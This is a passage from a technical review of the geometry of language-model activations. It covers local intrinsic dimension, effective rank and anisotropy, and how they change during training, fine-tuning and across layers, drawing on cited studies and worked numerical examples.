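These results don't establish the same bias for transformers trained on text. In a fully connected network, each layer's output replaces its input, so all the information has to pass through the layer that uses the fewest directions. In a transformer, information already in the residual stream can bypass such a layer.

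Measurements of transformer weights are also inconclusive. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino found that the stable rank of the attention matrices (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square) dropped sharply early in training on text and then levelled off. But Lee and colleagues cite work by Abbe and colleagues (2023) in which the weights gained rank during training. Both findings could be right, because a matrix can gain new directions with small singular values while its largest singular value grows relative to the rest.

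### Low-dimensional paths through the weights

Some very low dimensions in this literature describe how the weights change during training, not the activations. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers of width 128, with attention but no feed-forward layers, to add up marked numbers in a sequence and give the remainder after division by 8 or 16. Xu saved the weights every 100 steps and treated each saved attention matrix as a point with 16,384 coordinates. Three or four principal directions captured 90% of the variance along the resulting path. The number of directions was similar across random starts, but the directions differed.

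A path can look low-dimensional without any special structure. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the first principal direction of a random walk with independent steps accounts for about 61% of the variance, and the first six account for 90%. Three or four directions is only slightly fewer than six. When Xu added feed-forward layers, which ordinary language models have, the training paths had more dimensions and no longer clearly collapsed.

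The dimension of the path that the weights follow during training doesn't limit the dimension of the activations. If the weights never change, the path has dimension zero, but the activations still vary with the input, possibly in every direction.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) uses "intrinsic dimension" differently, for the number of directions in which a model's weights must be free to change for it to learn a new task well. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa from scratch and found that this number kept falling during pretraining for several language tasks whose data the model had not seen. Pretraining therefore makes new tasks easier to learn with small adjustments. This change in the weights could happen however many local dimensions the activations had.

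### Gradients along a surface

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold, at least within small neighbourhoods. It argues that gradient descent then strengthens tangent directions, which run along the manifold, more than normal directions, which point off it.

Near any point, a smooth curved surface stays close to its tangent plane. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the tangent line takes you about 0.005 away from the circle, and moving 0.01 takes you only about 0.00005 away. In general, if a point on the manifold is a small distance $t$ from a reference point, its displacement has a tangent part $v$ of size about $t$ and a normal part $n$ of order $t^2$, which comes from the curvature.

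The gradient for a linear layer's weight matrix $W$ is an average of products between the error signal $e$ at the layer's output and the layer's input. Measured from the reference point, that input is $v + n$, so the gradient splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_W L = \mathbb{E}[e\,v^\top] + \mathbb{E}[e\,n^\top]$$

The tangent part of the update is at most of order $t$ and the normal part at most of order $t^2$, so the ratio of normal to tangent updates should be of order $t$, which is small near the reference point. These are only upper limits, however. If the error signals for different points mostly cancelled in the tangent directions, the tangent part could be much smaller than its limit, and this estimate of the ratio would not hold.

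Bernas and colleagues suggest that the bias reinforces itself. As the weights respond more to tangent directions, the model's predictions depend more on those directions, and so do later gradients. Attention could add to the effect because its scores multiply two activations, which gives a purely tangent term of order $t^2$, a mixed term of order $t^3$ and a purely normal term of order $t^4$. The residual stream then carries the strengthened directions into later layers.

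The bias should be strongest for frequent tokens if they stay close to their reference points. One test of this tracked vocabulary embeddings across training checkpoints, after an initial period of rapid change. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, more frequent tokens moved less around their average position, with a correlation of about -0.5. The correlations were weak in two EuroBERT models, at about -0.2 and 0.1. This evidence is indirect because the test measured how much each embedding moves during training, while the argument depends on how far a word's activations spread across contexts in a single model.

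They also measured gradients in ten language models. For selected tokens, they used the leading principal directions of activations from the first 30% of training as a proxy for the tangent directions. They then compared the gradient energy (the squared size of the gradient per direction) in these proxy directions with the energy in an equal number of directions at right angles to them. Early in training, the proxy directions usually had at least ten times as much energy. Removing them also usually made the gradients more even across directions than removing the comparison directions did.

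The difference generally shrank by the last 30% of training. In the larger EuroBERT model, the energy ratio fell from 21 to 2.3 at the middle layer and from 21 to 1.6 at the last layer. But it rose from 69 to 256 at the output of the same model's first layer, and from 66 to 337 at ModernCamemBERT's middle layer. The researchers used the directions they had found early in training for both periods, so some of the decline may have occurred only because the tangent directions had moved.

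The large ratios also have a simpler explanation. The gradient is a product of error and input, so if errors are similar in size, gradients are larger along the principal directions because the input varies most along them. A solid cloud that was long in some directions and thin in others would therefore pass the energy test without containing any manifold.

Most importantly, the argument can't explain why activations have few local dimensions, because it assumes a low-dimensional manifold. If the manifold has 12 tangent directions, the argument implies that those 12 are favoured, but not why there are 12 rather than 1,000. It could help explain why such a manifold persists once it has formed, and also anisotropy, which other researchers have linked to the gradients of rare tokens and details of the optimiser.

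The argument also doesn't imply that the model will use few directions overall. On the closed curve in 50 dimensions, a direction that is normal at one point is partly tangent at others, so updates along all the tangents would together strengthen all 50 dimensions.

### Effective rank after pretraining

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and some methods raise the effective rank while others lower it. Li and colleagues followed a Tülu 3.1 model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, through three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Direct preference optimisation then trained it to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct.

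Effective rank rose throughout the first two stages and fell throughout the third, reinforcement learning, as the model's answers became less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solved more after reinforcement learning than before it when given 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when given 256. The earlier model's wider range of answers seems to have helped when it could make many attempts.

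Fine-tuning can also lower the effective rank. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast series of numbers. Its effective rank on ordinary text, averaged across layers, fell from about 165 to 25, and its text predictions got worse. On number series, the average fell from about 50 to 27, though the effective rank rose in the middle layers. When they trained the same architecture from random weights, its effective rank on number series fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps.

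The value of 165 for ordinary text is about 16% of the model's 1,024 coordinates and far above the usual estimates of local dimension. Whatever concentrated the variance in this model during pretraining still left it spread over many more directions than are found near a single point.

### Local dimension during pretraining

A few studies have measured local dimension itself during pretraining. Lee and colleagues followed Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In all three, local dimension changed sharply after about 1,000 steps, when performance on language tasks also began to rise. Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia models of different sizes, using simple template prompts. Models of different widths therefore seem to go through much the same changes, which is consistent with their similar local dimensions at the end of training.

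Cheng and colleagues found that the peak in local dimension across layers is absent in untrained models, so training must raise the dimension of some layers relative to others. Lee and colleagues found that early in training, local dimension reflects the surface variety of the text because of the architecture, and that it comes to reflect meaning only through training.

Measuring the local dimension of activations in untrained models of different widths would directly test whether training lowers it. If the dimension were already around ten at every width, training could not be the reason it is low. If it grew with width before training and then fell to the same level in every model, training would be a much stronger candidate. The studies of predictions point towards the second result, since Du and Tanaka-Ishii found a far higher correlation dimension with random weights, but activations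 may not behave like predictions.

### Local dimension and grokking

The clearest link between local dimension and learning comes from a small arithmetic task in *Less is More* (Ruppik et al., 2025). Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 to add numbers modulo 197, keeping only the remainder after division by 197. For example, 155 plus 88 is 243, so the answer is 46. They trained it on 10% to 50% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

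Models sometimes learn their training examples perfectly but only much later start to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. All the models here quickly became almost perfect on their training sums. Within 60,000 steps, those trained on 25% or more of the sums also learned to answer new ones correctly, but those trained on 10% or 15% did not.

Ruppik and colleagues measured the local dimension of last-layer activations on the training sums by applying TwoNN separately to the 64 activations nearest each sampled one and averaging the results. This average rose in every run during the first few thousand steps. In the runs that later generalised, it then fell, starting at about the time accuracy on new sums began to rise. In the runs trained on 10% and 15% of the sums, it stayed roughly flat. Local dimension therefore distinguished the two groups of runs, although their training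 accuracy looked the same.

A likely reason is that a model has to keep thousands of pairs of numbers apart to memorise their answers. Once it has learned to add, it can treat all 197 pairs with the same answer alike after computing that answer, so its activations can vary in fewer ways.

However, the result is a correlation. Learning to add might lower the local dimension, or a lower dimension might make the general solution easier to find. The training also used weight decay, which keeps pulling weights towards zero and could cause both changes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the local dimension directly and see whether the models still generalised.

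### Local dimension in fine-tuning

Researchers can see how fine-tuning changes activations by running the same text through a model before and after. Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has a width of 768, on 10,000 examples from a collection of dialogues. They then measured local dimension on 60,000 token activations from dialogues held out from training, using neighbourhoods of 128 activations.

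Fine-tuning on dialogues clearly lowered the local dimension on held-out dialogues but hardly changed it on other kinds of text. The standardised difference, which is the change in the average divided by the spread between tokens, was 1.19 on the dialogues, 0.1 on Wikipedia text and 0.08 on Reddit comments. On the dialogues, the local dimension fell at every layer, and most in the intermediate and last layers.

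The text was the same before and after fine-tuning, so the change in the estimate must come from the model. Fine-tuning might have removed directions in which the activations vary, or it might have gathered the activations into tighter groups and so changed which points are neighbours. Osman and colleagues found that an estimate can depend heavily on whether an activation's neighbours come from the same word, and this can change with the model even when the texts stay the same.

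The local dimension of a model's activations can fall early in fine-tuning and then rise again. Ruppik and colleagues trained a model based on BERT to recognise emotions in dialogue. The average local dimension of its activations dropped from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass through the data, then climbed back to about 8. The error on new dialogues rose strongly over the same period, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training examples. In another task, keeping track of what a user wants during a conversation, the dimension levelled off at about the time accuracy stopped improving.

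Fine-tuning can also noticeably change the local dimension on other kinds of text. Fine-tuning GPT-2-medium on Wikipedia lowered the local dimension on Wikipedia but raised it on dialogues and Reddit comments. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on exam questions and found that the local dimension rose even on that kind of data.

| Study | Fine-tuned on | Measured on | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
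| Roger and colleagues | Number series | Ordinary text | Effective rank | About 165 to 25 |
| Roger and colleagues | Number series | Number series | Effective rank | About 50 to 27 |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Dialogues | New dialogues | Local dimension | Clear fall (1.19) |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Dialogues | Wikipedia and Reddit | Local dimension | Almost none (0.1 and 0.08) |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Emotion labels | Dialogues | Local dimension | 9.94 to 7.25, then about 8 |
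| Doimo and colleagues | Exam questions | Exam questions | Local dimension | 14 to 21 at the peak layer |

The results may disagree because the two studies built their point clouds from different tokens. Ruppik and colleagues mixed tokens from all positions in many dialogues, while Doimo and colleagues used only the last token of each question. Fine-tuning on exam questions could make different subjects or answers easier to tell apart at the last token, even if activations elsewhere in the text became more alike.

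In both cases the local dimension changes by only a few. The BERT-based model had a local dimension of about 10 before fine-tuning, in a space of 768 coordinates. Fine-tuning can adjust the local dimension to a task, but most of the gap between the local dimension and the number of coordinates existed before it.

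## Anisotropy and whether it lowers the local dimension

Trained models use directions unevenly. Bernas and colleagues describe this anisotropy as concentration along a few dominant directions, "effectively reducing the intrinsic dimensionality" of the space. Whether anisotropy lowers the local dimension depends on which kind it is. A large offset shared by all activations makes their cosine similarities high but doesn't change the local dimension. Having most of the variance in a few directions can lower an estimate of the local dimension, but only when the concentration is extreme.

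### A shared offset

Take a cloud of points in 100 dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with variance 1 in every direction. Two random points are nearly perpendicular, so their average cosine is about 0. Now add the same constant vector $c$ to every point. The average cosine becomes roughly

$$\frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + 100}$$

where 100 is the cloud's total variance. An offset of length 10 gives an average cosine of 0.5, a length of 30 gives 0.9 and a length of 100 gives 0.99.

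Adding $c$ to every point leaves the distances between points unchanged, because $(x + c) - (y + c) = x - y$. TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE use only distances, so their estimates stay the same. The covariance doesn't change either, so the effective rank is still 100. The shift therefore makes the cloud almost as anisotropic as possible by cosine similarity without lowering its dimension.

The formula is also useful for real activations if their lengths are fairly similar and you replace the 100 with their total variance. An average cosine of 0.8 means the offset accounts for about four fifths of the activations' average squared length. The average cosine does not describe the shape of the cloud around the offset.

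### A few dominant directions

At a finite scale, an estimator misses any direction in which the data's spread is much smaller than the distance between neighbours, although the exact local dimension still includes that direction.

Suppose the cloud has 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in five directions and a smaller $s$ in the other 95. In the five wide directions alone, a typical point is about 0.5 from its nearest neighbour. The 95 thin directions add a separation of about $14s$. When $s$ is 0.01, this is only 0.14, so the distances depend mostly on the wide directions. When $s$ is 0.1, it is 1.4, and the thin directions affect the distances strongly. The estimates below are rough calculations for TwoNN.

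| Standard deviation in the other 95 directions | Variance in the five wide directions | Effective rank | Estimated local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100 | About 55 |
| 0.1 | 84% | About 12 | About 30 |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | About 5 | Between 5 and 6 |

The exact local dimension is 100 in every row, and the first row's estimate is 55 because there are too few points. In the second row, five directions carry 84% of the variance, but the estimate is still about 30, well above the effective rank. It falls to around five only when the other 95 directions have almost no variance.

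A single dominant direction matters even less. In a 50-dimensional cloud of 10,000 points, putting 90% of the variance in one direction lowers the estimated dimension from the mid-thirties to the low thirties. The drop is small because a point's nearest neighbours have similar values in that direction but still differ in the other 49.

Concentrated variance could explain a local dimension of about a dozen in a space of thousands only if about a dozen directions carried nearly all the variance. Lee and colleagues found that the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the variance grows in proportion to model width, so a fixed dozen can't carry nearly all of it in their models. Individual layers of other models could still have variance concentrated enough to lower an estimate of the local dimension.

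### The narrow cone and rare tokens

Most early research on anisotropy in language models used cosine similarity, which mainly detects the offset. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) averaged the cosine similarity between the activations of 1,000 randomly chosen words in each of three models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, had an average near zero. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

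Ethayarajh's description of this result, that activations occupy a narrow cone, became the standard picture. A narrow cone can contain a cloud of any dimension, just as a three-dimensional football fits in a narrow cone when seen from across a field. The picture therefore doesn't show that the model wastes most of its space, although it suggests this.

The high baseline makes raw cosine similarities misleading, so Ethayarajh subtracted it before comparing words. After this correction, words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most varied activations across contexts. This fits the higher local dimension that Osman and colleagues later found for prepositions in balanced samples.

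Also in 2019, Gao and colleagues described a related problem in vocabulary embeddings, called representation degeneration, and traced it to rare and unused tokens. A model scores each token by taking the dot product of its embedding $e_i$ and the final activation $h$. Training with the cross-entropy loss pulls the correct token's embedding towards $h$ and pushes every other embedding away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push it away from $h$. If the final activations point in similar directions, rare tokens should all drift the same way.

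In 2021 Biś and colleagues showed that the anisotropy of vocabulary embeddings, which lie in a narrow cone, came mostly from a shift of their average away from the origin. When they measured from that average instead, the embeddings spread almost evenly in all directions.

### The optimiser's part in the shift

The rare-token explanation leaves out the size of each push. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the pushes and the pull cancel. If the model gives the correct token $t$ a probability of $p_t$ and every other token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the sum of all the embeddings by

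$$\sum_i \Delta e_i = \eta\Big[(1 - p_t) - \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\Big] h = 0$$

For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.7, its embedding moves towards $h$ by 0.3 units and the other embeddings move away by a total of 0.3 units, so the average embedding doesn't change.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, for a token's embedding, this running average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. The embedding of a token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore moves about 100 times as far for the same gradient. As a result, the updates to different tokens' embeddings no longer cancel, and the average embedding drifts.

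To test this, they made a version of Adam, called Coupled Adam, in which all the embeddings share one running average. They trained GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens, three times with each optimiser. Their isotropy measure, which is 1 when embeddings favour no direction, was between 0.10 and 0.44 with standard Adam and between 0.83 and 0.98 with Coupled Adam. The length of the average embedding fell from 63–82% of a typical embedding's length to 1–3%.

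This is unusually strong evidence for a cause of the shift, because changing one part of the optimiser removed nearly all of it. But the experiment concerns vocabulary embeddings, and the offset in later layers could have another cause. It gives no reason to expect that removing the shift would raise the local dimension, since moving all the embeddings by the same amount would not change the distances between them.

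### Attention as a cause

Rare tokens do not seem to be the only cause of anisotropy, because models without them have it too. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested models that read characters or bytes instead of words and word fragments. All of them had a high average cosine in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes tended to have higher values than the rest.

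Transformers trained on speech and images also had high cosines. In the three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. The image transformers varied more, and one, MiT, was close to isotropic. Most of the image networks that used convolutions instead of attention were isotropic too. Rare words therefore can't be the whole explanation for anisotropy, and attention is a plausible cause.

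Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy helps attention focus sharply on a few tokens. Attention takes the dot product of one token's query vector $q_i$ with the key vector $k_j$ of each token it can attend to, then turns these scores into weights with softmax. When the researchers added a large constant vector to the inputs of an untrained BERT layer, the weights became sharper. They also found that as a BERT model trained, the average query and average key in most attention heads came to point in the same or opposite directions, and the attention weights became sharper over the same period.

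Writing each query and key as an average plus a deviation, $q_i = \bar q + \delta q_i$ and $k_j = \bar k + \delta k_j$, shows which part of an offset could have this effect:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta q_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta k_j + \delta q_i \cdot \delta k_j$$

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. Aligning the average query with the average key increases only the first term, so it can't sharpen attention by itself. A larger average query increases the third term, which shifts attention toward the same few keys for every query. An offset could therefore help a head attend to certain tokens regardless of context, but not to different tokens for different queries.

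The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), included no measurements from training and did not determine whether the drift sharpens attention or sharp attention causes the drift. The later measurements show that the two develop together, which is consistent with either direction.

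Godey and colleagues also conclude that anisotropy does not always come from a shared drift, because in some models the average cosine didn't rise and fall with the length of the average activation. But that length also depends on the lengths of the individual activations, which can change from layer to layer. If every activation is first rescaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean. So whenever the average cosine is high, the rescaled activations are offset from zero, even if the length of the unscaled average doesn't track the cosine.

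In 2024, Machina and Mercer disputed the claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers, pointing to large Pythia models that are close to isotropic. They attributed this to the normalisation after the last layer. Schulte and Rügamer later measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the hidden layers of Pythia-6.9B, with a sharp drop at the final layer, where that normalisation applies. Whether a model counts as anisotropic can therefore depend on which layer is measured. The model's nearly isotropic output shows that a transformer need not pass an offset on to its predictions, though it may still need one in earlier layers.

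### Outlier coordinates

A few coordinates can produce most of the anisotropy in a layer. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies found large values in the same two coordinates of almost all of BERT's activations. Suppose 767 coordinates of an activation vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one more is always 40. The average cosine similarity between two activations is then about 0.68, although the activations vary in 767 independent directions.

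Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). In the models they tested, these coordinates responded particularly to full stops or to the first position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between tokens in the first position was above 0.99. Among tokens in other positions, the average was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

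An outlier coordinate that has the same value for every token only adds to the offset, but one that is large for just a few tokens can also dominate the variance. For example, if a cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 coordinates, and one point in every thousand is moved 1,000 units in the same direction, that direction carries about 57% of the variance. The cloud then looks highly anisotropic even after centring. But the TwoNN estimate hardly changes, because it averages over all the points, and 99.9% of them still have the same neighbours at nearly the same distances.

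### Isotropy inside clusters

Activations also form separate clusters, and the distances between clusters can hide how evenly each one is spread. Cai and colleagues argued in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that isotropy exists in language models once one accounts for this structure. They found isolated clusters as well as low-dimensional manifolds. If the same activations are isotropic within their clusters and lie on low-dimensional manifolds, anisotropy can't be the cause of their low dimension.

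In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021), Rajaee and Pilehvar checked the claim about isotropy. They grouped activations by position, moved the centre of each group to the origin and measured isotropy again. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the earlier work reached a different result because it used cosine similarity.

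That explanation is plausible, because centring a cloud brings its average cosine close to zero almost regardless of its shape. A long, thin cloud centred on the origin has as many pairs pointing in opposite directions as in the same direction, so their cosines cancel. The average cosine can therefore show that centring removed an offset, but not whether the remaining variance is spread evenly across directions, and in GPT-2 it apparently was not.

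A perfectly isotropic cluster could still have a low local dimension, as the closed curve in 50 dimensions does. Finding isotropy inside clusters rules out anisotropy as the explanation for their low dimension, but doesn't support any particular alternative.

### Whether anisotropy is a defect

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a flaw because it makes unrelated words look similar, and because removing the offset had improved older word embeddings that ignored context. Several groups then designed methods to make transformers more isotropic. Ding and colleagues tested three of these methods while fine-tuning existing models for language understanding, translation and summarisation, and found that none gave consistent improvements.

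The method that evened out the variance most also harmed performance most. In German-to-English translation, it raised a multilingual model's isotropy score from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.8 to about 16.3. On some language-understanding tasks, it made models give the same answer to every question. The researchers advise against correcting anisotropy to improve performance.

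Coupled Adam had better results. At 20 billion training tokens, it lowered the smallest model's prediction loss from 3.03 to 2.97 and the largest model's from 2.68 to 2.65. At 5 billion tokens, the loss changed little and accuracy on other tasks did not improve. Coupled Adam also raised the correlation between embedding cosines and human ratings of word similarity from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55.

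These findings may be compatible. Ding and colleagues changed models that had already adapted to their anisotropy, and the most harmful method made the variance equal in all directions. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk prevented a shift in the embeddings from forming, but let the embeddings vary unevenly around their average. The shift could be a minor defect of the optimiser, while the uneven variance could be useful to the model.

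Other researchers go further and defend anisotropy. Bernas and colleagues cite one study in which keeping or increasing anisotropy during training often improved performance. They also cite an argument from another study that full isotropy can conflict with clustering. Godey and colleagues think anisotropy may help by allowing sharp attention. Anisotropy clearly causes problems when comparing activations by cosine, though subtracting the average usually removes much of the problem. The evidence that it harms the model's own predictions is much weaker.

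### Anisotropy and local dimension measured together

A few studies have measured both anisotropy and local dimension. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) centred the activations at each layer and measured anisotropy as the share of variance along the direction of greatest variance. Centring removes the activations' offset from the origin, so this measures only how concentrated the variance is. They estimated local dimension with TwoNN on shuffled batches of at least 4,096 activations from Wikipedia text. Two other local estimators gave results that correlated with TwoNN's.

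In decoders, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does, anisotropy was highest in the middle layers. In encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, it was more even across layers. Cheng and colleagues and Doimo and colleagues found peaks in local dimension around the middle of decoders, where the estimates should be lowest if anisotropy were what lowered the local dimension. They used only the last token of each prompt, so their results are only suggestive evidence against that explanation.

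Anisotropy and local dimension don't simply move in opposite directions during training either. Razzhigaev and colleagues followed models from the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama families. Early in training, anisotropy grew and the local dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply. Anisotropy then levelled off, and the local dimension later fell. That fall resembles the compression that Li and colleagues saw in effective rank, but growing anisotropy alone can't explain it if anisotropy had stopped growing by then.

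The comparison averages the dimension over layers, which could hide opposite changes in different layers. The largest direction's share of the variance also doesn't show how the remaining variance is spread over the other directions. As the 50-dimensional cloud showed, one direction can account for most of the variance with little effect on the dimension estimate. A fairer test would compare the local dimension at each layer with the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the variance.

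Schulte and Rügamer also compared the local dimension of their last-token clouds with the offset. The average cosine was about 0.2 in the hidden layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 0.8 in those of Pythia-6.9B. The offset therefore accounts for about a fifth of the average squared length in the first two models and four fifths in the third. In all three, the estimated dimension rose and fell in a similar pattern across the layers, while the average cosine stayed nearly constant.

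Cosines between activations also depend on the choice of point cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues found that they rise with depth in a Llama model when the activations come from tokens in a single prompt. Schulte and Rügamer expect this, because those tokens share a context and increasingly take in information from one another. So a cosine measured on one kind of cloud shouldn't be compared with a local dimension measured on another.

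Covariance entropy did track the dimension in their experiments. They subtracted the average activation before calculating the entropy, so it can't have reflected the offset. Concentrated variance may therefore still contribute to the changes between layers.

The offset is a separate property of language models and, however large, cannot explain a low local dimension. Concentrated variance is better described as accompanying low dimension and sometimes lowering the estimates further. The size of this effect probably differs between layers, and comparing each layer with Gaussian data of the same covariance would measure it. The local dimension also rises and falls with depth while the cosines stay level, so something else the layers do to the activations must explain that pattern.

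## What the layers do to the dimension

Local dimension changes considerably across the layers, even though the text and the width stay the same. In most models it starts low, peaks in the early or middle layers and falls towards the output. The layers' processing must cause these changes, and it might also explain why the dimension is low at every layer.

### The rise and fall across layers

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* gave an early description of this profile in the ESM-2 models, which fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and the iGPT models, which predict an image piece by piece. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the activations over each sequence and applied TwoNN. In three ESM-2 models of increasing size, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more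 than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. In the iGPT models, the dimension had similar peaks but fell only to about 22.

Cheng and colleagues made the most complete study of this profile in language models. They compared OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They gave the models passages from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of web text, code and books. They then estimated the dimension of the clouds of last-token activations with GRIDE, most often by comparing the distances to each point's 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours.

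In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had another peak near the output, which was lower than the main one except in OLMo. Lengthening the passages from 20 tokens to 128 gave very similar results in the two models tested.

The peak was higher in larger Pythia models, with most of the increase between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and little more at 12 billion. It grew proportionally less than width. With shuffled text, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on the passages making sense. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the exact dimension cannot rise with depth, so these profiles describe the dimension at the scale of the sample.

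### What the activations contain at the peak

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's activations to find out what information the layer holds. Probes for surface facts, such as the length of a sentence or whether it contained a given word, became less accurate as the dimension rose. Other probes were trained to detect swapped words, a word that didn't fit the meaning, or two events in an implausible order. These reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak and mostly kept it afterwards. The accuracy of classifiers for toxic comments and for the sentiment of film reviews also levelled off within the peak.

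The researchers also checked whether passages kept the same neighbours from one layer to another. For each passage $i$, they found its nearest neighbour $j$ in layer $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank $r^B_{ij}$ in layer $B$. The information imbalance averages these ranks over all $N$ passages:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

The imbalance is close to 0 if neighbours in $A$ are still neighbours in $B$, and close to 1 if the two sets of neighbours are unrelated. The imbalance from each layer back to the first was highest around the dimension peak, so passages that were neighbours at the peak had often been far apart at the input.

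The imbalance between different models was low at the peak, so the models were grouping passages in similar ways. The peak is therefore unlikely to be only noise, because noise would raise the dimension but would not give passages the same neighbours in separately trained models.

Models that predicted text better also tended to reach the peak earlier. The rank correlation between prediction error and where the peak began was 0.65, calculated from 15 combinations of model and text source that included only five models.

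Valeriani and colleagues found the clearest information about meaning after the peak, where the dimension was low. In the protein models, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours in those layers belonged to the same broad evolutionary group, compared with 40% at the last hidden layer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ partly because the earlier one averaged over tokens and measured meaning by nearest neighbours. A trained probe can find a fact stored along one direction even if other directions determine which points are close together. Meaning could therefore be present at the peak but become the main influence on distances only later, once other variation has shrunk.

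### The dip within a single prompt

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite profile. The researchers took the activations of all the tokens in one prompt, formed the matrix of dot products between them, and calculated the entropy of its eigenvalues. This entropy is much like the logarithm of the effective rank, except that the average activation isn't subtracted first. In Pythia, the entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger models and later in training. In BERT, where every token can attend to the whole text, the entropy stayed high.

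*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found the same dip in newer models. The dip was absent from a version of Gemma 3 altered so that each token could also attend to later tokens.

These studies used different point clouds than Cheng and colleagues did. The entropy measures how much the tokens within one prompt differ from each other, while a last-token cloud shows how much prompts differ from each other. So the tokens within each prompt could become nearly identical while the prompts stayed far apart in many directions.

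The result also depends on the measure and the text, not just the point cloud. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) also studied tokens within single documents, but they used an estimator based on nearest neighbours. They found that the dimension mostly peaked in early to middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Zhang and colleagues, who studied models working through mathematics problems, found that local dimension dipped in the middle layers.

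Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced most of the entropy dip to one token. In many models, the activation of the marker at the start of the text suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Call its squared length $M$ and the total squared length of all the other activations $R$. Along the marker's own direction, the squared components add up to $M$ plus whatever the other tokens contribute, so the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the prompt's activation matrix satisfies

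$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the marker.

For example, if a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the marker has length 1,000 and every other activation has length 1, then $M$ is a million and $R$ is 999, so one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total. The exponential of the entropy then gives a dimension of at most about 1.015, however the other 999 activations are arranged. The marker would hardly change a TwoNN estimate, just as with the outlier coordinates.

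The researchers tested this by removing the first layer's feed-forward update to the marker in Llama 3 8B. The marker's activation then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that these huge activations appear abruptly in one layer, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that some models build them up in several stages.

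| Study | Point cloud | Measure | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 passages | GRIDE | Peak in most models |
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Eigenvalue entropy | Dip |
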